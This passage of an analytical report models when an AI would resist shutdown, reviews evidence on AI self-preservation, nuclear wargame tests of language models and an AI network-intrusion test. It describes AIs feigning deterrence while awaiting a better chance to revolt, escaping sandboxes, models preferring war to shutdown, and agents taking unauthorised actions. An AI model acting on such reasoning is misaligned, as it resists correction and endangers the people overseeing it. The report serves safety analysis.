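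Saklakov also claims that almost any misaligned AI would eventually remove the threat of shutdown. Yet in four of the six examples he works out, the AI does better by complying.

Saklakov's most important simplification is that confrontation always succeeds. This gives the AI such complete dominance that people can deter it only by inflicting heavy losses on it even if it wins. A real system would have to consider the possibility of failure, which Saklakov does not model but which is simple to add. Suppose the AI succeeds with probability q and failure is worth nothing to it. If confrontation inflicts no losses on the AI, its expected value is 99q, so it is the better choice only if q is above 50.25/99, or about 51 per cent.

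| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of complying | Chance of success the AI needs | Its critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.99 | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 50.25 | 51% | 49% |
| 10% | 9.17 | 9% | 91% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% | 99% |

The last column uses the usual formula, with W set to 99, D to 0 and Y to the value of complying. An AI that people will probably leave running has a lot to lose in a failed revolt, so it needs to be very sure of winning. One that expects a shutdown at the end of the current step will revolt even with a small chance of success. Losses from the confrontation itself also discourage revolt. If these came to 10 units whether or not the revolt succeeded, the AI in the second row would need a 61 per cent chance of success.

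Lower stakes thus restore deterrence, but people can't achieve this just by deciding never to use the switch. Deterrence requires that an AI face a greater chance of shutdown if it behaves badly than if it behaves well, but in Saklakov's model the chance is the same for any AI that has not yet seized control. A cooperative AI has less to fear from people as they get better at telling good behaviour from bad.

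An AI that complies may also be waiting for a better chance to succeed. Saklakov acknowledges that delay could benefit the AI if it were becoming more capable. Suppose its chance of success is 60 per cent now but will be 90 per cent in ten steps. An attempt now is worth 59.4, while complying for ten steps and then making the attempt is worth about 82, even allowing for the risk that people shut it down in the meantime. Until then, it would behave just like an AI that people had deterred.

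Saklakov also considers a game in which people can either trust the AI or shut it down first. If the AI would lose by fighting, mutual trust can last, because neither side gains by abandoning it. If the AI would lose nothing, people expect it to turn on them, so they shut it down first. He keeps the AI's incentive to fight fixed for simplicity, but notes that it could grow if the AI expected an attack. In the table, when the chance of shutdown rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance of success that the AI needs drops from 51 to 9 per cent. People who suspected a deterred AI of planning a revolt could therefore give it a reason to attempt one.

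### Does an AI have a stake in running on?

All these figures assume that the AI values its own operation. If it were indifferent to shutdown, W and Y would be equal and its critical risk would be zero. But an AI doesn't have to fear death to resist shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes resistance to the pursuit of a task, which an AI can't finish once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), makes the same point.

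The stakes for such an AI depend on what would happen to its task after a shutdown. If a replacement had a 90 per cent chance of finishing the work, and failed resistance would ruin the work, the AI's critical risk would be 10 per cent. If people meant to give the replacement a different goal, yielding might be worth nothing to the AI. In that case, a promise to store its weights would not give the AI a reason to yield, though a promise to finish the task might.

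An AI with many copies has less reason to fight for any one of them, but people may also have less to threaten it with. Suppose an AI has 100 copies and values each equally. If people want to stop one copy, and would delete all 100 after failed resistance, the AI's critical risk is (100 − 99)/(100 − 0), or 1 per cent. If they could find only two copies, failed resistance would still leave 98 running, and the critical risk would be (100 − 99)/(100 − 98), or 50 per cent.

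Several researchers have tried to show that AIs would commonly resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that they rely on stronger assumptions than they have defended. Survival may help an AI achieve one of its goals but not its goals as a whole, which might include respecting people's wishes. Thorstad is mainly concerned with AIs whose actions would lead to a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would frustrate many goals.

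One argument Thorstad examines is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an AI that can stop people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it itself. Under six assumptions, if the AI prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably stop people from pressing it. Thorstad objects that this leaves out the effect of a request. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request might also alert an AI to a danger it had missed.

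Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar start instead from the limits of training. Many reward functions, the rules by which an AI scores outcomes, can fit the same training but score outcomes differently in a new situation. For each one that favours shutdown, others may favour staying on. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, most AIs in that situation would resist shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal odds because AI systems apply what they learn to new cases, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. Saklakov's claim about almost all misaligned AIs has the same weakness, because it relies on a count of possible reward functions, which doesn't show which ones training will produce.

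These replies work best for an AI that cares at least a little about what people want. An AI that doesn't care has no reason to honour a request and may not mind a danger that threatens only people. Thorstad shows that the case for widespread resistance is incomplete, which leaves open how likely resistance is.

Chin and Yang report in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that language models in experiments have done everything from complying fully with a shutdown to overriding it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that might help an AI escape human control. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible" based on two studies. The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Three of the reviewers rated whether each study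 measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory. Both self-preservation studies got a cautionary rating on all three.

The reviewers mainly doubt the design of the tests. Both studies put models in artificial crises and made the threat to their goals obvious. In one, a harmful act was the only option that would preserve the model's goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. Some reasoned about what was good for the organisation rather than for themselves. In the other study, the behaviour became much less common when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat. The models might also have been playing a role. But neither study looked for less obvious kinds of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources, so the tests could have missed some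 self-preservation as well as exaggerated it.

The review covers systems only up to mid-2025 and selected studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Tests of this kind are also weak evidence of how much a model has at stake. A model that resists when resistance carries no penalty may value continued operation greatly or hardly at all. To estimate its critical risk, researchers would have to vary the chance that resistance fails and the consequences of complying, and see when the model stopped resisting.

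### Proposals to lower the stake

One approach is to make the AI unsure what people want, so that it treats a shutdown as useful guidance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences and learns about them from the person's messages, which can include an instruction to shut down.

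A hypothetical example shows when the machine would obey. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −20. Disabling the off switch and going ahead is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If the person would stop only a bad plan, leaving the switch alone is worth 9. But if the person would also stop three in ten good plans by mistake, leaving it alone is worth only 6.3, so the machine does better to disable it. The approach therefore works only if the AI cares about people's preferences and has reason to trust their judgement. Conitzer adds that people might recognise a danger and still leave the AI on because they liked the benefits.

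Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad examines, train AIs to be neutral about how long they run. They want an AI that prefers one future to another only if it would run for the same length of time in both. Such an AI would have no reason to fight for more time. They tested the idea in simple grid worlds, where the AI collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The training encourages it to choose short and long games equally often, and to collect as many coins as it can in whichever it chooses. The trained agents came close to doing both.

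Thorstad objects that an AI trained to be neutral about how long it runs would also ignore good reasons to keep working. If a short game offered one coin and a long game 100, a neutral AI would choose each equally often and average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary one would get 100. The loss has no upper limit in coins, although with only two lengths to choose from, the AI averages at least half the best score. A developer might not accept such a loss if its competitors didn't have to. Accepting it would make more sense for a system that could do great harm by resisting shutdown than for one that people could easily unplug. Experiments in grid worlds are also weak evidence about whether the training would work on a system that capable.

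Conitzer goes further and suggests making shutdown the AI's main goal, with useful work second. The AI would run inside two sandboxes (isolated computing environments), one within the other. Developers would make the inner one just weak enough for a dangerously capable AI to escape, and would put a shutdown button outside it. For example, the inner sandbox could open when anyone visited a certain website, so an AI that gained unrestricted web access could visit the site and then switch itself off. A weaker AI could not reach the button and would keep working.

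This would reverse the AI's stakes. It would have no reason to resist a shutdown, but people could no longer use the threat of one to deter it. It might even do harm to bring one about, or create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. Conitzer also doubts people would use the method properly. After a shutdown, they might restart the system with a stronger inner sandbox, and repeat this until the safeguard was useless. Or the AI might find the button only years later, when people had come to depend on it. His informal proof that the method would work assumes that developers anticipate every dangerous ability, that abilities don't make sudden large jumps, that the AI presses the button as soon as it can, and that people then stop building stronger systems.

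In *Existential Indifference*, Mao (2026) makes a more speculative proposal, an AI that values its own continuation only as a means to its goals. An AI that merely defers to people could still value survival in itself. But this indifference doesn't solve Russell's coffee problem, because survival may still serve the AI's goal. Mao would therefore also stop the AI from treating its own existence as something it could change, and accepts that it might still deceive people to achieve its goal.

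An AI might also learn to sound indifferent while still preferring to survive. Mao recognises this danger, but the paper's evidence can't rule it out because it comes from the language of texts that AI models wrote. Developers who were unsure could combine this training with a conditional promise to preserve the AI. The promise would do little harm if the indifference were real, and would help to deter the AI if it were not.

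### What people stand to lose

Early in a dispute over one AI system, people may have little reason to take risks. If they value full control at 100 and disaster at 0, leaving the system on might be worth 95, which gives them a critical risk of 5 per cent. Late in a conflict over who controls the world's computers and weapons, giving in might be worth 0, and their critical risk would be 100 per cent. People would then be fighting for survival, which Mack argues is when they fight hardest, but the AI might already be too strong for their resolve to matter.

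People could get from the early dispute to the late one through a series of small concessions. Suppose they lose 5 with each concession and consider only the next one.

| Value of what people still control | Value after the next concession | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5% |
| 50 | 45 | 10% |
| 25 | 20 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

If the chance of a shutdown causing disaster stayed at 20 per cent, humans would keep conceding until they had lost about three-quarters of what they started with. The danger would probably grow as the AI became stronger, so they might wait even longer. But if they realised at the start that the concessions would end in total defeat, yielding would be worth nothing and their critical risk would already be 100 per cent. Their resolve in an early dispute therefore depends on whether they see it as isolated or as the first of many.

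Growing dependence on the AI would weaken their resolve, because they would lose more even if a shutdown succeeded. Suppose leaving the AI on is worth 60 to them and a successful shutdown is worth 100. Their critical risk is then 40 per cent. If heavier reliance on the AI lowers the value of a successful shutdown to 70, their critical risk falls to about 14 per cent.

The people who profit from an AI may not want to shut it down. A company might value a safe shutdown at 60 and continued operation at 80, because shutdown would end its revenue. It would leave the AI on even if a shutdown involved no danger. Members of the public who bore the risk without sharing the profits might value a safe shutdown at 100 and continued operation at 20, which gives them a critical risk of 80 per cent. While the company controlled the decision, the AI would only have to keep the company happy to avoid shutdown,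 and the public's greater resolve would matter only if the public could get a government to intervene.

Rivalry between groups makes it harder for them to agree to shut down an AI. Saklakov points out that one group might want to shut an AI down while another kept it running for economic or strategic advantage. A group that feared its rivals' AI might build its own or try to win control of theirs, perhaps by offering the AI rewards for loyalty. Each group could see shutting down its own system as giving in to the others.

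Giving more groups an off-switch would not necessarily make people safer. If ten groups could each shut an AI down, and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any step, the total chance would be about 1 per cent. In the extended version of Saklakov's model, the AI would then need only a 51 per cent chance of success to rebel, compared with 92 per cent with one group. Saklakov suggests that groups might monitor the off-switches jointly, so that each could trust the others not to misuse AI and all could keep the chance of shutdown low. They could also require unanimous consent for a shutdown, but then any group that profited from the AI could block a justified one.

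## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Most of what we know about how language models handle escalation comes from simulated nuclear crises. In the main tests, the models played or advised states and had no stake of their own in the outcome. The tests can therefore show how models reason about threats and what makes them escalate, but not how much danger an AI would accept to protect itself.

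Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, putting five models in charge of invented nations. All five escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The same paper describes a 2025 follow-up with twelve newer models, in which some nuclear strikes violated a supervisor's commands and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

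### Payne's tournament

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a more elaborate simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*, with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash leading rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had the larger and more accurate nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army, so each had the advantage on a different part of the escalation ladder.

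On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it meant to do and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, adapted from Kahn's ladder: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, and 21 steps from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions.

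Any action from nuclear signalling upwards also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental. The game therefore contained a version of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance".

No model chose any of the eight concessions, though models that were losing sometimes fought less violently. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

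Payne concluded that threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Of the 285 explicit conditional threats he counted, 27 per cent were followed by the opponent de-escalating on the next turn, and 73 per cent by the opponent carrying on as before or escalating. The threats tended to fail, but the 73 per cent combines opponents who escalated with those who ignored the threat. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats and often did not back them up, so the figures mostly describe responses to a player whose threats others had learned to discount.

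Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne's prompts invited them to consider doing so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Accidents twice took GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war after it had chosen a less extreme action. Gemini chose all-out war once, on turn 4 of a game whose briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive.

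### Deadlines and the value of yielding

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. The deadlines reversed the ranking of the models. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
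|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents came to treat escalation as safe. But it could suddenly escalate against them when there was a deadline. In one standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and needed 5 to win outright. Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won.

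In a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited strike and won that game too.

Critical risk may explain why a deadline would matter so much. A side that holds back early can still hope to recover, so it gives up little by yielding on any one turn. On the last turn, a losing side that holds back is certain to lose. Yielding is now worth less to that side, while the territory is worth the same, so it should accept more danger. An AI that expects people to shut it down at the end of the current step is in a similar position.

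Payne could not separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stakes, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines. Two of the four described a threat to the survival of the nation or its government, while the open-ended scenarios concerned alliances and shifts in power. Still, GPT-5.2 won all four of its games in the two deadline scenarios that did not mention survival and only two of four in those that did, so talk of survival can't be the whole explanation. The samples are very small, though, and Claude's fall from 100 to 33 per cent is a difference of four games.

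### Nuclear threats or nuclear use?

Journalists often reported that 95 per cent of Payne's games went nuclear, but they disagreed about what that meant. The paper uses the figure both for the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons and for the share with "tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes with battlefield weapons. Payne's tables give rates for each model, which we can convert into counts because every model filled 14 of the 42 places in the tournament.

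| Highest level reached | Players, out of 42 | Games, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 41 | 21, with both sides in 20 |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 32 | 20 |
| Threat of strategic strikes or above | 18 | 16 |

The 95 per cent figure is right in both senses, because each happens to be 20 games out of 21. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond signalling. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical nuclear use at about 75 per cent of games. That figure may actually be the share of players who reached this level, which was 32 of 42, or 76 per cent.

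A player could reach "tactical use or above" without firing a nuclear weapon, because two of the steps above a battlefield strike are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if these came from three separate games that ended without a strike, nuclear weapons went off in at least 17 of the 21 games (81 per cent), though some of those strikes may have been accidents.

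### Rules that rewarded escalation

Payne's scoring helps explain why the models escalated readily. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a concession could only widen that gap. Strategic threats also earned less territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The models didn't have the formula, but they received the results of each turn and could learn from them.

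The rules also affect what we can conclude about escalation dominance from the games. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority in the open-ended games but lost all of those it played against other models. He concluded that superior weapons gave no leverage to a player whose opponents thought it would not use them. But territory depended mainly on which escalation steps the players chose, and the size of their forces mainly affected how quickly those forces wore down, so a player willing to escalate would have done well even with a fairly weak arsenal.

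In one game, Claude credited its opponent with escalation dominance because the opponent was willing to accept more risk. Payne often uses the term in the same way, but Kahn's definition leaves out willingness to accept risk, so the tournament is better evidence about resolve than about dominance.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of a game. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000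 answers.

The researchers told each model it was an adviser. In the escalation scenarios, it could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% |
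| Qwen3 | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | Under 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% |

The two nuclear options together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of these answers were threats. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. As an adviser answering one question at a time, it almost never recommended using a nuclear weapon, but it reached the level of tactical nuclear use or above in every one of Payne's deadline games.

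The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Only the order of the options differed between runs. This is a reason for caution about Payne's results as well. He ran only six games for each pair of models, spread over different scenarios, and some might have ended differently if repeated.

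### Why the framing test cannot isolate stakes

One part of the benchmark comes close to testing the effect of stakes. The researchers posed each escalation question in three versions. The first was the question alone. The second added a sentence describing a threat to the state's survival and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The third kept the survival sentence but mentioned a tactical strike instead. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often in the second version than in the first.

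| Model | No added sentences | Survival and strategic strike | Survival and tactical strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | 24.0% | 21.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | 17.0% | 15.5% |

In the third version, only DeepSeek's increase was significant. The survival sentence always appeared with a sentence about a nuclear strike, so the models may have been responding to the suggestion of a strike rather than taking more risks because they had more to lose. Some models do seem to respond to the suggestion. DeepSeek and ERNIE chose nuclear options significantly more often when the second sentence named a strategic strike than when it named a tactical one, although both versions said that survival was at risk.

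To separate the two effects, researchers would need one version with only the survival sentence and another with only the strike sentence. Those versions still would not measure critical risk, because the scenarios don't say how likely each choice is to end in disaster. A better test would state that likelihood and vary the value of yielding. If a model gave the same advice to a state that could tolerate yielding and to one that could not, the stakes would not be affecting its advice in the way the formula predicts.

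In *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes*, Tangermann reports that Tong Zhao, a nuclear security expert at Princeton, doubts that models understand stakes as people do. The benchmark can't settle this. The choice of country made more difference than the added sentences, with nuclear options at 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. In a sample of answers, the researchers found models reasoning from each country's actual policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so the models were partly working out what that state would do.

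### Training texts or game design?

*I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) makes two main criticisms of such experiments. The first is that games between language models provide data about language models, not about human crises. People design wargames to study human judgement, and a model can't stand in for a frightened president. The second is that the texts models learn from favour coercion. Strategists such as Schelling and Kahn wrote at length about threats and resolve, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private.

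The first criticism matters little here, since the question is how AI would behave. Whether a model's habits came from Cold War books also matters little for predicting its behaviour. A model that had learned from them to treat every concession as dangerous would still be a difficult opponent. But the second criticism makes it harder to apply the results to an AI with its own goals. A model that imitates a strategist when asked to lead a nuclear power might behave quite differently when defending something it values.

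Training texts also can't easily explain why the same model is restrained in one test and aggressive in another. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the aims of the game matter more. They had AI players act for two nuclear states with a border dispute, and let them describe their own moves and set their own goals. The states avoided war, and did so again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance somewhat in its favour. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

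Of these tests, this one comes closest to changing a side's military advantage and its aims separately, and only the aims made a difference. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and the new weapons may have been too small an advantage to matter. They also say that their results can't rule out the training-text explanation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) also found that framing had a strong effect in a game about Greenland. When the prompts stressed coercion, the rate of escalation across eight models rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent.

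Payne suspects that a later stage of training also matters, in which developers reward models for answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. This could have taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless defeat was certain. He had no access to OpenAI's training details, so this is a guess. If he is right, a model that passes a safety test in calm conditions may still escalate under pressure.

### Later tests and the limits models recognise

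Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026) compared balanced, dominant and desperate positions in several languages. Anthropic's three Claude models launched a nuclear strike in a combined 52 of 180 English runs from balanced or dominant positions. From a desperate position, Claude Opus launched in 90 per cent of English runs but only 43 per cent of Japanese ones. The change of language greatly affected Opus's decision even though it did not raise the stakes, as desperation might have.

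GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every position and language, but it had chosen nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of the benchmark's escalation answers. This gap makes it hard to speak of a model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

Evidence on the newest models is thinner. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test from November that included Claude 5.5 models. It reports that Grok would rather drag people into a war than be switched off. The test at least gave a model something of its own to lose, but only in a made-up situation.

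Whether a war between people and AI stays limited also depends on where the models stop escalating. People have treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as the main line since 1945. In Payne's games, the models recognised that line but crossed it readily, and most stopped only at the destruction of cities. The benchmark's models, by contrast, recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of escalation answers. If an AI drew the line at all-out war and its human opponents drew it at the first nuclear explosion, the AI could make a move that was limited by its own standard but not by theirs.

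## A cyber test of December 2026 and what an AI could threaten

In the simulated nuclear crises, researchers gave the models their weapons. An AI in a real conflict with people would have to find its own means of doing harm, and it could reach computer networks without a body. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this ability in late 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network without human help. To have escalation dominance, an AI would also have to be better off than people after they responded.

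### The Zero Energy result

A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company with weak defences. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack networks of that kind once it had access to them.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike on earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a way in. It told the models to gain administrative control of the research division's systems and gave them no further guidance.

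| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one more run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

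Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do against a different one.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, was looking for intruders or trying to stop them. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block, although they still had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had turned off some of the built-in protection in Windows because it worked badly in the simulation. The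 network was also small and had no real users or cloud services.

The lack of internet access also held the models back. AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results, so it treats them as a minimum.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. He also warned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Still, he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

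### Three tests of dominance

An AI that could break into networks would have escalation dominance only if it could do serious harm at that level of conflict, survive the human response, and keep running without labour, power and chips supplied by humans.

In the critical-risk formula, D is the value of disaster to each side. Greater harm lowers D for people, while D is higher for an AI that would survive the disaster and does not depend on human industry.

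Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose an AI in a dispute over its shutdown values winning at 100, giving in at 50 and destruction at 0. Giving in is worth 50 because people have promised to preserve the AI. People value a safe shutdown at 100 and leaving the AI on at 60. If the AI retaliates, the result is worth 50 to people when the AI can do little harm and −100 when it can do a lot.

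| What the AI can do | AI's critical risk | People's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm, and it would not survive | 50% | 80% |
| Serious harm, but it would not survive | 50% | 20% |
| Serious harm, and it would survive until supplies ran out (worth 25 to it) | 67% | 20% |
| Serious harm, and it would survive and supply itself (worth 50 to it) | 100% | 20% |

The AI in the second row does not have escalation dominance, because carrying out its threat would destroy it. It could still deter people from shutting it down, much as a small nuclear power can deter a large one. An AI therefore doesn't have to pass all three tests to weaken a limit set by humans. But only an AI that could also survive and supply itself would be no worse off after a disastrous conflict than if it had yielded.

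### Could an AI do serious harm?

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI considers its results to support this rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy closely resembles the second condition, but a simulation can't show that a model meets the first, which concerns real systems.

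*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is a little more cautious. It found that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses. But the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular's and AISI's findings are compatible if "hardened" covers a range of defences, and AISI's setup error may also have helped the models.

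Attackers are already using AI outside the laboratory. On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits in Britain, announced disruption to some of its online services. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, later said that AI tools appeared to have enabled a cyber attack on the department. Some services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Regular payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that it had lost customer data, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports. The government has not said who was responsible or which tools they used.

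The NCSC learned of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The NCSC said that the recent attacks exploited old weaknesses, and that the AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no abilities that ordinary tools lacked.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs, so an attacker could fail against most targets and still break into many. The evidence therefore supports the claim that an AI could cause costly disruption. Neither Zero Energy nor the attack on the benefits department comes close to showing that an AI could cut off a country's electricity or water for weeks, which would be much more serious.

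### Could it survive the human response?

Nobody responded to the attacks in Zero Energy, so the range could not test whether an attacker would survive a response. Irregular's results are more useful here. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent on avoiding detection, up from 51. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders.

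RAND also saw one AI model use progress that a different model had made against the same target, which saved it time and money. If defenders defeated one AI but only partly cleaned up after its attack, a second AI might not have to start from scratch.

People may also be slow to notice that they need to respond. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half affected an outside party. One Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. The article is an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company, which has a commercial interest in the problem. Even so, if a developer can take 72 days to notice what its own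 system did, it may take longer to find a copy hiding on someone else's computers.

AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that the public versions have. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also monitors high-risk users. These measures mainly restrict people who use the model through OpenAI's service, and the monitoring would not cover a copy running elsewhere.

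A developer also can't withdraw a model once anyone can download its weights. Haigh expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the leading models by four to six months, down from the six to ten months AISI estimated in 2025. AISI cautioned, though, that the narrower gap did not show whether these models would reproduce the most recent jumps in ability.

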